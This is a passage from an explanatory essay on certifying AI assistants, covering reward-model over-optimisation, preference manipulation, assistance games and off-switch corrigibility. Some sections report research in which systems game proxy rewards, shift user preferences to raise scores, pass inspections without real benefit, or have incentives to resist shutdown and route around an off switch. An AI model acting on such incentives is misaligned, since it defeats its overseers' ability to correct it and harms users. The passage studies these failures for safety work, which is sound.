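| Largest mistake allowed, m | Lowest possible p | Worst-case regret of C | Worst-case regret of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
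| 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With an allowance of 1, p may be as low as 0.2. C's guarantee rises to 1.6, and A becomes the best plan to certify, with a guarantee of 1.0. This certificate is true for the user who merely accepted the default, because his mistake lost him exactly 1 point. It would also be true if a mistake of that size had another cause, such as overlooking a plan.

The wider allowance makes the inspector's conclusions less precise. No plan passes at a threshold of 0.5 any more, and further answers help her less. If the user also picks D over C, she can no longer certify D with zero regret, because with an allowance of 1 his answer implies only that p is at most 0.75. D's worst-case regret is then 1.0, no better than the guarantee she already had for A.

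The inspector also has to justify the size of the allowance she makes for the user's mistakes. An allowance of 2 is always safe in this example, because B can never beat A by more than 2 points, but it makes his choice uninformative. If she uses a smaller allowance, she is assuming a limit on how badly he might choose. Experiments in which his preferences are known could show the usual size of his mistakes, but the guarantee depends on the largest mistake he could make. A user who accepts A without looking at B could lose the full 2 points, so she should at least check that he opened both plans before she counts his choice as evidence.

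## Does the guarantee survive when the system optimises the estimate?

Even an inspector with the right model of how people choose will make some errors in estimating their preferences. The damage these errors do depends partly on how the system uses the estimate. A system that searches for the highest-scoring option will tend to find one that the estimate overrates, because an error in an option's favour raises its score.

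Suppose a reward model scores baskets for the grocery assistant from 0 to 100. It is right about 999 baskets in 1,000, but it gives the remaining one, which is worthless, the top score. Its average error is only 0.1 points. If the assistant draws n baskets at random and orders the one with the highest score, the chance that it orders a worthless one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 1% for 10 baskets, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. A certificate based on tests with 10 baskets therefore can't cover the same assistant choosing among 1,000, even with the same reward model. The certificate has to state how many options the system searches.

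Researchers call this problem over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward model's average error, ε, is an average over the data that developers tested it on, and an optimised system produces a different mix of outputs. If a policy makes no option more than C times as common as it is in the data, the policy's true and estimated average rewards differ by at most Cε. This limits the regret of a system that picks the policy with the highest estimate:

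1. The estimate may undervalue the best policy, by at most Cε.
2. The chosen policy scores at least as high as the best policy by the estimate.
3. The estimate may overvalue the chosen policy, by at most C′ε, where C′ is that policy's own multiple.
4. The regret is therefore at most (C + C′)ε.

If ε is 0.1 and the inspector wants to certify a regret of 5 points, the two multiples can add up to no more than 50. In the example, choosing among 1,000 baskets makes worthless ones 632 times as common as they are in the data, so an average error of 0.1 points becomes 63 points.

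The multiples depend on coverage, which is how well the data represent the options that matter. If a worthless option makes up less than 0.1% of the data, a reward model with an average error of 0.1 points can still give it the maximum score. A system that can choose that option every time could then have a regret of nearly 100. If every option makes up at least 1% of the data, the same average error allows an error of at most 10 points on any single option, so the regret is at most 20. An inspector could lower that limit to 5 by reducing the average error to 0.025. Covering every option this well is feasible for a menu of 100 options, but a chatbot has so many possible answers that almost all of them are missing from any dataset.

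### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers usually limit how far the optimised system may depart from a reference policy, such as the chatbot before optimisation. They often measure this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. The limit helps, but rare errors can still become common. With a KL limit of 1, worthless baskets could rise from 0.1% of orders to 22%. Keeping them below 5% would require a limit of about 0.15. No such limit corrects harm that the reference policy already causes.

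Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that combines departure with the quality of the estimate. They assume that the estimated and true rewards have a positive correlation, r, over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [estimated gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are improvements over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they reach and the actions they take there. It counts large increases in rare events much more heavily than KL does. The rise from 0.1% to 22% is a departure of 1 by KL and about 48 by χ². The proof takes four steps:

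1. Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy.
2. Subtract r times the true reward from the estimate. The remainder is error, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies can raise the average of this error by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²).
4. Any estimated gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

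Suppose the reference policy is the household's own shopping, r is 0.8, and one standard deviation of the true reward is 10 points. An assistant with an estimated gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 is truly better than the household by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations, or 3.75 points. If the assistant departs further from the household's shopping, raising χ² to 4 and its estimated gain to 1.0, the lower bound falls to (1.0 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25 standard deviations. Under the guarantee, it could then be as much as 2.5 points worse than the household, even though its estimated gain has risen.

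The formula also gives an upper bound on regret if the reference policy is already good. If the household's own shopping is within 6 points of the best possible, the first assistant's regret is at most 6 − 3.75 = 2.25 points and the second's is at most 8.5, so only the first passes a threshold of 5. The first formula can also be used to compare outcomes with and without the system.

However, the correlation, the 10 points and the 6 points all depend on the true reward, so the inspector has to get them from somewhere other than the estimate. The guarantee fails if the assistant does anything the reference policy never does, such as ordering from a shop the household has never used. It may also be too weak to show any benefit. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the formula never gives a figure above zero.

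They tested different limits in simulations where the true reward was known. In the traffic simulation, the true goal was short journeys, but the estimate rewarded high average speed. Without a limit, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while other drivers waited indefinitely. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions |
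|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Insulin dosing shows why limiting only the actions can fail. The estimate was higher when less was spent on insulin, so the system gave slightly less at each step. Each dose was close to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. An assistant that manages a household's food for a year has the same problem, but a chatbot that answers one question at a time doesn't, because its answer doesn't affect the next question.

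The figures in the table are for the best-performing strength of each limit. The researchers could identify that strength because they knew the true reward, and an inspector without that knowledge might choose a worse one.

### How far can a system optimise?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of over-optimisation. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised chatbots against the smaller models and watched the gold score. When the chatbot picked the best of n answers, the gain in gold score closely followed

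gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

The inspector can't use these curves directly, because the score she sees keeps rising after the gold score has peaked. A KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit another. Reinforcement learning, which retrains the chatbot, used far more KL than picking the best of n answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

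Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of human feedback to the picture. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons and with a KL limit of K, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. To benefit fully from its data, a developer should therefore raise K roughly in line with log(pM). A higher limit can't increase the possible gain but leaves more room for errors. The logarithm makes extra feedback surprisingly weak. If p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the maximum gain by only about 8%.

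Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's general shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. However, the formula gives an upper limit on the gain, while an inspector issuing a certificate needs to know the least that the system will achieve. The paper also proves a minimum, but for a reference policy and a set of comparisons chosen to make it achievable. Normally distributed rewards also give little probability to the rare disasters that a certificate should rule out.

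### Optimising a cautious estimate

Another remedy is pessimism, where the system maximises a lower confidence bound on the reward. If the reward model gives an unfamiliar basket 100 points with a margin of error of 100, and a familiar one 80 points with a margin of 5, a pessimistic assistant compares 0 with 75 and orders the familiar basket.

If the system chooses the policy with the highest lower bound, the data need to cover the best policy well, rather than every policy. Suppose the lower bounds hold for all policies at once. The chosen policy then has a true value of at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best policy's lower bound. Its regret is therefore no more than the gap between the best policy's true value and its lower bound. An uncertain estimate of a bad policy no longer matters, because the uncertainty lowers that policy's bound.

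*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that a policy based on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic one comes close to the best achievable accuracy, provided the data have adequate coverage. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, statisticians can measure the relevant coverage by

√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x / n)

Here x is the difference in features between the best policy and a reference, n is the number of comparisons, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ, where z is the difference in features between the two options in a comparison. A smaller value of this term means better coverage. Suppose the best schedule differs from the reference only in keeping the user's weekly lunch with a friend. If the two options differed on the lunch in one comparison in 100, independently of their other differences, the term is ten times as large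 as if they had differed on it in every comparison. If they never differed on it, the data give no bound on the regret.

Pessimism about rewards can also lead to high regret. In the scheduling example, after the user picks plan A over plan B, his weight on saving time, p, is between 0.4 and 1. A pessimistic assistant would choose plan D because it scores at least 2.4 whatever p is, while plan C might score only 2. But D's regret could be as high as 2, compared with at most 0.4 for C. The inspector has to decide whether to certify a minimum score or a maximum regret.

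The margins also have to be wide enough. In the Atari game Seaquest, nearly all the sampled reward functions overrated a policy that did nothing, so a pessimistic system would have overrated it too. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set the margins using held-out preference data. Their proof assumes exchangeable data and a correct behavioural model, and it shows how quickly errors in the model weaken the guarantee. At one setting of the method, an average error of 5 percentage points in the predicted choices can raise the limit on how often the margins miss the true reward differences from 10% to 20%. They also prove that the margins can bias the system, and that more unlabelled training examples don't remove this bias. In their main experiment, the method correctly predicted which of two chatbot answers ranked higher in 66.6% of cases, compared with 66.5% for the standard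 method.

### Letting data set the limit

A developer could choose the permitted departure by trial and error, but might then pick a version that looked safe only by luck. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid this by making the choice part of the statistical test:

1. Start with a safe policy, whose risk is already at or below the limit α, and a set of its past actions that people or a program have judged.
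2. Cap the optimised policy so that no action has more than β times its probability under the safe policy. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. Estimate the capped policy's risk from the past actions, giving more weight to those it would take more often. Count one unseen case as bad, with the largest weight that any action could have.
4. Start with a very low β and raise it until the estimated risk would exceed α.

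Suppose the safe assistant places an unusual order in 1% of weeks and the optimised one in 80%. With a β of 0.5, about 2.4% of orders are unusual, and with a β of 2, about 9% are. The inspector has 999 judged orders from the safe assistant, 10 of them unusual. At a β of 2, each unusual order has a weight of about 9, and the unseen case adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimated risk. The policy meets a 5% limit if no more than four of the unusual orders were bad and all the usual ones were fine. Without a cap, each unusual order has a weight of 80, and the unseen case alone adds 7.4 percentage points. The optimised policy would then fail even if all 999 orders were fine, because 10 unusual orders are too few to certify a policy that mostly places unusual orders.

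The resulting risk is at most α plus a term that grows with how much replacing one past case would change β. The guarantee requires a limit on how bad any outcome can be, and requests must keep coming from the same distribution. The developer must also calculate how likely each policy is to take each action. Computing the exact weights takes too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in their experiments.

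The method kept the rate of rule-breaking choices near a 20% target on three datasets where a program selected its own training examples. In a test modelled on designing biological molecules, more than 80% of the designs broke the rules without the method. Setting the method to tolerate a rule-breaking rate above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no control, because the program wasted fewer attempts. These results are useful for research tools, but a household would accept much less rule-breaking. In these tests a computer could check every rule, whereas a person would have to judge whether a grocery order had harmed the household.

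Like conformal risk control, the method limits average risk across people and samples, so one household could face a higher risk. Its guarantee covers only changes the system makes to its own behaviour. For changes in the household's requests, Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring and recalibrating.

### When the system changes the person

An assistant can also improve its score by changing what its user prefers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of the system's actions.

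In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step does best by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have a similar objective.

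Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. A system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it ignores the trust users will lose later. Some companies might therefore reduce one kind of influence by lengthening the horizon and another by shortening it.

Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer learns his preferences, the system will try to keep him believing them. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because he will keep asking for more of the same. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into years of unhappiness.

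This allows a system to pass an inspection without serving anyone better. Suppose the scheduling user's p is 0.2, so he mostly wants quiet, but the assistant gives him plan C every week. His regret is 1.6, and the assistant fails at a threshold of 0.5. After a year without quiet hours, he has lost the habit and his p has risen to 0.6. The inspector returns, correctly estimates his new preferences and finds that C is now the best plan, with a regret of zero, so the assistant passes even though it still chooses C every week.

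### What renewal has to detect

Assumption (b) of the sample certificate is that the household's preferences stay the same for twelve months. An inspector renewing the certificate could check this by comparing the household's new choices with its old ones. She could also calculate regret under both the old and new preferences. This would expose the scheduling assistant, because C's regret is still 1.6 under the user's old preferences. But requiring an assistant to pass under both could penalise it for following a user who changed his mind for his own reasons, such as a new job.

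She would therefore need to know how his preferences would have developed without the assistant, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. They define influence as any departure from it. Nobody can observe this evolution for a single user who has the assistant. With a large group, a company could give the assistant to some randomly chosen people a year later than to others, and compare the two groups' choices just before the later group starts. If 30% of those still waiting and 36% of those with the assistant chose plan C over plan D, the company would need about 960 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. Detecting smaller changes would require much larger groups, and the comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

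Ordinary monitoring would be a poor substitute. An alarm that goes off when a user's requests change would go off whether the cause was the assistant's influence, a new job or a price rise. It might also miss cases where the assistant prevents a preference from changing.

A difference between the groups would show that the system influenced people, but not whether that influence was bad. People use tutoring and therapy software partly because they want it to change them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and conclude that each can either lead to unwanted influence or be so cautious that the system may have to do nothing.

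The cautious objective closest to a certificate of benefit requires that the person be at least as well off with the system as without it, judged by every set of preferences the system could lead them to have. An inspector could, in principle, add this requirement to the comparison with life without the assistant. It permits influence that the person would welcome under all of these preferences. For Bob, however, only doing nothing meets the requirement, because any policy that ever shows him a conspiracy theory is worse than doing nothing by his original preferences.

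## Can a system that stays uncertain about preferences be certified instead?

An inspector who certifies an assistant against one estimate of a household's preferences has to defend that estimate for as long as the certificate lasts. She could instead certify the process by which the assistant learns what the household wants, decides when to ask, and stops when someone tells it to. The assistant would then never treat an estimate as final. Russell's three principles describe such a machine, and the assistance game formalizes them.

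### One reward, known to one player

At each step of an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person takes an action a_H in situation s, the machine takes an action a_R, and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). θ stands for the person's preferences, which only she knows. The machine's policy can depend on everything it has observed, but not on θ. Both try to maximise the return averaged over chance events and the machine's prior over θ.

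Because both players want the same thing, the machine benefits from asking questions and the person from teaching it. Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI* gives an example in which a paperclip is worth $0.49 to a person and a staple $0.51. The robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar, and considers every split equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples, she gets the most immediate value, $1.02, but the robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up two cents but shows the robot that she is almost indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

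Without such teaching, a robot may learn less than it needs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers plain inverse reinforcement learning when every action that is best for the person's true goal is also best for another goal. It proves that seeing her take such an action can't make the robot certain of her goal, however reliably she chooses.

### Why an uncertain machine would keep its off switch

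A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective while off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. In their model, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

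Suppose the action is worth +10 points to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise, and she always knows which.

| Choice | Expected value | Value at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10p | 6 |

Waiting is better because the person blocks the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. Even at p = 0.99, waiting still helps, though only by 0.1 points.

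Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

When p is at least one half, deferring beats acting only if e is below 1 − p. The machine therefore defers only while it estimates that the person is less likely than itself to be wrong about the action. At p = 0.6 it still defers to a person with an error rate of almost 40%, but at p = 0.99 an error rate of 1% removes the incentive to wait.

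Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Making the machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem either. In their simulations, a machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

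### Which errors matter

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines this weakness with an assistant, Rob, who is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the answer he receives is always right. But Alice might lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, Rob will book without asking if his prior is confident enough.

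The 1.2% limit assumes that Alice is wrong as often about a hotel she would love as about one she barely cares about. Under the Boltzmann model, most of her errors would be about hotels she barely cares about. With β = 0.5, she would answer wrong about 2.8% of the time, but asking would still be worth about 40.4. With β = 0.1, as in the sample grocery certificate, asking would be worth only about 39.5 and Rob would book. An inspector therefore has to know how serious people's errors are as well as how common they are.

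A person can also give a bad answer because she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that when the machine has private information, the best joint strategy sometimes requires it to avoid shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a household that hasn't heard about a product recall might block a sensible substitution. Giving the person and the machine more information or communication never lowers their expected payoff, so an assistant should explain its proposals.

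Neth also questions whether machines will always choose to learn. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, provided that she maximises expected utility and is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, or is not certain that it will update this way, can rationally refuse free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines would at best approximate it.

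Even a machine that values learning may not defer. At ε = 2%, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. He would still get a perfect score on a certification test that only counted how often an assistant asks.

### A mistake in the program or the prior

Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a programming mistake can make a machine incorrigible even when it is uncertain about preferences.

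In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky action. The risky action is worth 2 points if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. A programmer has made a sign error in one machine in ten, so that machine values the risky action at 2 or 54 points. It takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both values are higher than the safe action's 1 point. The person loses 50 points in half of these cases, or 5% of all cases. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5 points, more than the 2 points she could gain at best.

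An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine assigns a value of 0 to stopping and at least 2 to continuing. It is uncertain about θ, as recommended in the theory, but no value of θ would make it obey. A wrong prior can have the same effect. If the machine's prior gives no probability to the action being harmful, then p = 1, and Bayes' rule keeps p at 1 whatever the person does.

Carey compares this with a machine hard-coded to shut down on command. The person orders the safe action and shuts the machine down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 points on average. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct machine shut down. A reward that exactly matches what the machine expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off, but fails if avoidance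 brings even a trivial benefit.

Hard-coding shutdown still requires less of the designer. Carey argues for shutdown that depends on one small, verified module rather than on an error-free prior and reward function. An inspector can check such a module but must also show that the machine can't work around it.

### When the machine has finished learning

An assistant can learn to stop deferring even if its program has no mistakes. Suppose a household's answers are wrong 5% of the time and the assistant starts at p = 0.6 for a new kind of order. One approval raises p to about 0.97, so the assistant places the next order of that kind without asking. This is sensible if p is accurate, because the assistant is now less likely to be wrong than the household.

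*Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable machine would anticipate this process and resist shutdown from the start. Suppose a machine considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. The best outcome for each goal scores 100 by that goal and 0 by the others, and people left to themselves would reach an outcome that scores 60 by the right goal. The machine's expected score is about 33 if it guesses the goal and 60 if it shuts down. But if it stays on, watches people until it knows the right goal and then pursues it, it can expect nearly 100.

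People would welcome this result if the right goal were among the three. If it isn't, the machine settles on a wrong goal and has no reason to think people could do better. The article considers making the machine believe it can't learn anything more from people. But the machine deferred only because it thought their behaviour reflected the right goal, which would mean it could learn from them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise part of this problem. In their model, the machine learns about the objective only from the person's use of the switch. They note that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

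### Priors that keep every preference possible

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records Russell's reply and the response of Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell objects that the machine can become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gives the true one zero probability. He argues that a machine with a weak prior that rules nothing out would move gradually towards the truth, asking permission and acting cautiously while it still had something to learn. He adds that a slightly wrong reward function may be good enough, because people who get 99.9% of what they could have had will probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

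Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He believes any learning rule people can currently state would then lead it far from human values. He thinks even a perfect rule would produce a machine that needs no correction rather than one that accepts it.

Russell is right that the prior must include the true preferences, but it must also cover the ways people choose. In the scheduling example, an inspector who overlooked the effect of the default would almost rule out the user's true p, even if the prior included it. However, a prior that covered the ways people choose would include the anti-rational household that hates rye, and the inspector could not use purchases to distinguish it from a household that likes rye.

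In his second reply, Russell measures closeness by how well people fare. This describes a good outcome but doesn't show that a machine will reach it. An inspector would have to show that the prior contains a reward function that is close in this sense and that the machine would settle on it. Russell's *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* lists as a research topic safety margins for robots that are unaware of some of the things people value.

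### Regret when both sides learn

A certifier would learn more about a process from a bound on regret than from an incentive to defer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides such bounds for a game with T rounds. In each round the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They may start with no shared understanding of what her actions mean.

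Their measure, assistance regret, is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

where the best pair is the one that hindsight would pick for the person and the assistant together. They set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Their algorithms work as follows:

1. Once the assistant has a fixed response to each of the person's actions, she can work out her own best action. Planning for both therefore reduces to choosing the assistant's responses.
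2. Each added response improves the plan by less than it would have improved a smaller one. This property, submodularity, lets a fast algorithm get within a factor of 0.63 of the best plan.
3. The person's algorithm computes such a plan, changes it rarely and acts on it. The assistant's algorithm learns from the rewards and adapts when the plan changes.

The resulting regret grows in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the two agree in advance on a code in which sequences of her actions specify new policies for the assistant, regret grows only like √T. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve such results with an α above 0.63, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

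These learning results are strong, but they provide only weak support for the grocery certificate. If the best pair of policies would earn 80 points a week, the guarantee eventually approaches 51, which is worse than the 70 a household might earn by doing its own shopping. The guarantee also takes a long time to become informative. If each side has two actions and the constant missing from the formula is 1, the bound on average regret takes more than 40 trillion rounds to fall to 0.05, or about 1.3 billion with the shared code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may depend too heavily on the number of actions.

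The theorem's conditions are also demanding. The person must follow an algorithm, which households don't do when they plan their shopping. The assistant must see the true reward after every round, which requires a measurement of benefit that no inspector has. Preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round. An assistant that changes what its user wants, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, breaks this last condition.

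Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the last condition is necessary. Suppose the person has three possible preferences but only two signals, and the assistant earns 1 point for matching the preference and nothing otherwise. A code chosen in hindsight can convey the two most common preferences, which occur in at least two thirds of the rounds. Suppose also that an adversary chooses each round's preference after studying the earlier rounds. The assistant can read each signal as only one preference with a probability above one half, so at least one preference is matched no more than half the time, and the adversary picks that one. Regret against the full reward of the best code is therefore at least T/6, however long the person and the assistant have been learning.

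With N preferences and N − 1 signals, the bound is T(N − 2)/(2N), which approaches T/2 as N grows. By the same reasoning, the weaker 0.63 standard also fails with five or more preferences. Most households don't face an adversary this capable, but a seller who adjusts his offers to exploit an assistant's habits could come close. Preferences that merely respond to the assistant may do less damage, but the original guarantee no longer covers them.

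### A test in Minecraft

Assistance games with about ten possible goals gave researchers little evidence about whether the idea could work at scale. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person can see the design. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

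Their algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and a search program uses these predictions to plan under uncertainty. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, has to learn both tasks at once from very noisy rewards, and assistants trained with it learned to build little or nothing. The table shows results with a simulated person on designs that the assistants hadn't seen in training.

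| Assistant | Share of house completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | n/a |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also reduced the number of actions real players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built walls too high and a player removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

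The improvement over building alone is substantial, but the experiment took as given much of what an inspector would have to establish. The training and test designs came from the same collection of houses, so the prior suited the task, and success was measured against the exact design. Laidlaw and colleagues had to use recordings of people to learn a model of how they build, and they stress that an assistant can perform poorly if its model of people is wrong. They hope to extend the method to chatbots, whose usual training doesn't encourage them to stay uncertain about what a user wants.

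### What a certificate of the process could state

A certificate of the process would cover what the assistant does before it knows the household's preferences. One for a new version of the grocery assistant might read as follows.

> This certificate covers version 4.0 of the ordering assistant, including its learning procedure. With 95% confidence, the assistant places at most one in 1,000 orders of a new kind without the household's approval, based on 3,000 randomly sampled orders of a new kind with no exception. A separate module cancels pending orders on command, and a proof from the code shows that no other part of the software can alter or bypass it. The certificate applies to weekly orders of up to €150 from one supermarket, to one address, for twelve months. It assumes that (a) the household answers at most 2% of questions wrongly, (b) the assistant shows the household everything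 relevant to the answer, and (c) the assistant asks in use as it asked under test.

This certificate doesn't depend on the assistant's prior. If every proposal is worth +10 or −10 points, an assistant that always asks and obeys earns 10p − 10e per proposal, where p is now the share of its proposals that are actually good. Perfect answers would earn 10p, so wrong answers reduce the total by 10e, which is at most 0.2 points per proposal. The household is also better off than if it rejected everything, as long as p exceeds e. But this certificate doesn't limit regret as defined for the original one, because the assistant might never propose the best basket.

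Constant questions would also take up the household's time. If each question uses time worth 0.2 points, then at p = 0.99 asking is worth less than acting, even if the answers are always right. Certifying an assistant that skips questions when it is confident requires a further clause about the accuracy of its confidence. If it reports a probability of 99% for orders of which only 80% are good, acting without asking loses an average of 2 points per order instead of 0.1. An inspector could check the reported confidence by showing the household a random sample of these orders before the assistant places them. If the household answers wrongly 2% of the time, it should approve about 97% of the sample when the reported confidence is right, and about 79% when only 80% of the orders are good. This test requires a system that reports such probabilities. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's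 language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the off-switch game.

Assumption (a) is the hardest to support. To measure how often the household answers wrongly, the inspector needs cases in which she knows the right answer. She can plant orders for the wrong size of nappies, but she doesn't know the right answer when a household approves a weekly box of doughnuts and later regrets it.

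## Is what people choose a measure of what benefits them?

A household might approve a box of doughnuts on Friday and regret it on Sunday. An inspector with a perfect model of choice could predict both judgments, but she couldn't tell from the model which one an assistant should follow, or whether either matches what is good for the household. Every guarantee built on a reward function assumes that someone has already settled these questions.

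### The case for choice

Economists have tied welfare to choice for more than half a century. People usually know their own circumstances better than an outside expert, and an expert who overrules them substitutes her own judgement for theirs. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) distinguishes a version of this position in which choices matter because they reveal what a person really wants from one in which they matter simply because they are choices. On the second version, rye bread is better for a household if the household would pick it.

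The first version is hard to apply when choices conflict, because it is often difficult to explain convincingly what the person really wanted. Bernheim and Rangel therefore adopt the second version and repair it. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, under any framing. A framing is any feature of the situation that can affect the choice but shouldn't affect how we judge the result, such as which option is the default, how the information is presented, or when the person chooses.

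One way to separate framings from real features of an option is to ask what would change if somebody else made the decision. A planner who has to give someone a red or a green car can ask which one that person would pick, because a red car is red whoever chooses it. But "chosen by me on Friday" stops being true once the planner chooses. An assistant that shops for a household is in the planner's position, so the inspector should treat the day of the week as a framing.

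Suppose the scheduling user takes whichever of plans A and B the software has ticked, but never takes plan C when B is available. By this criterion, B is better than C, and A and B are unranked. An inspector could fail an assistant that picks C when B is available, but she couldn't calculate its regret, because the criterion doesn't measure how much better B is than C.

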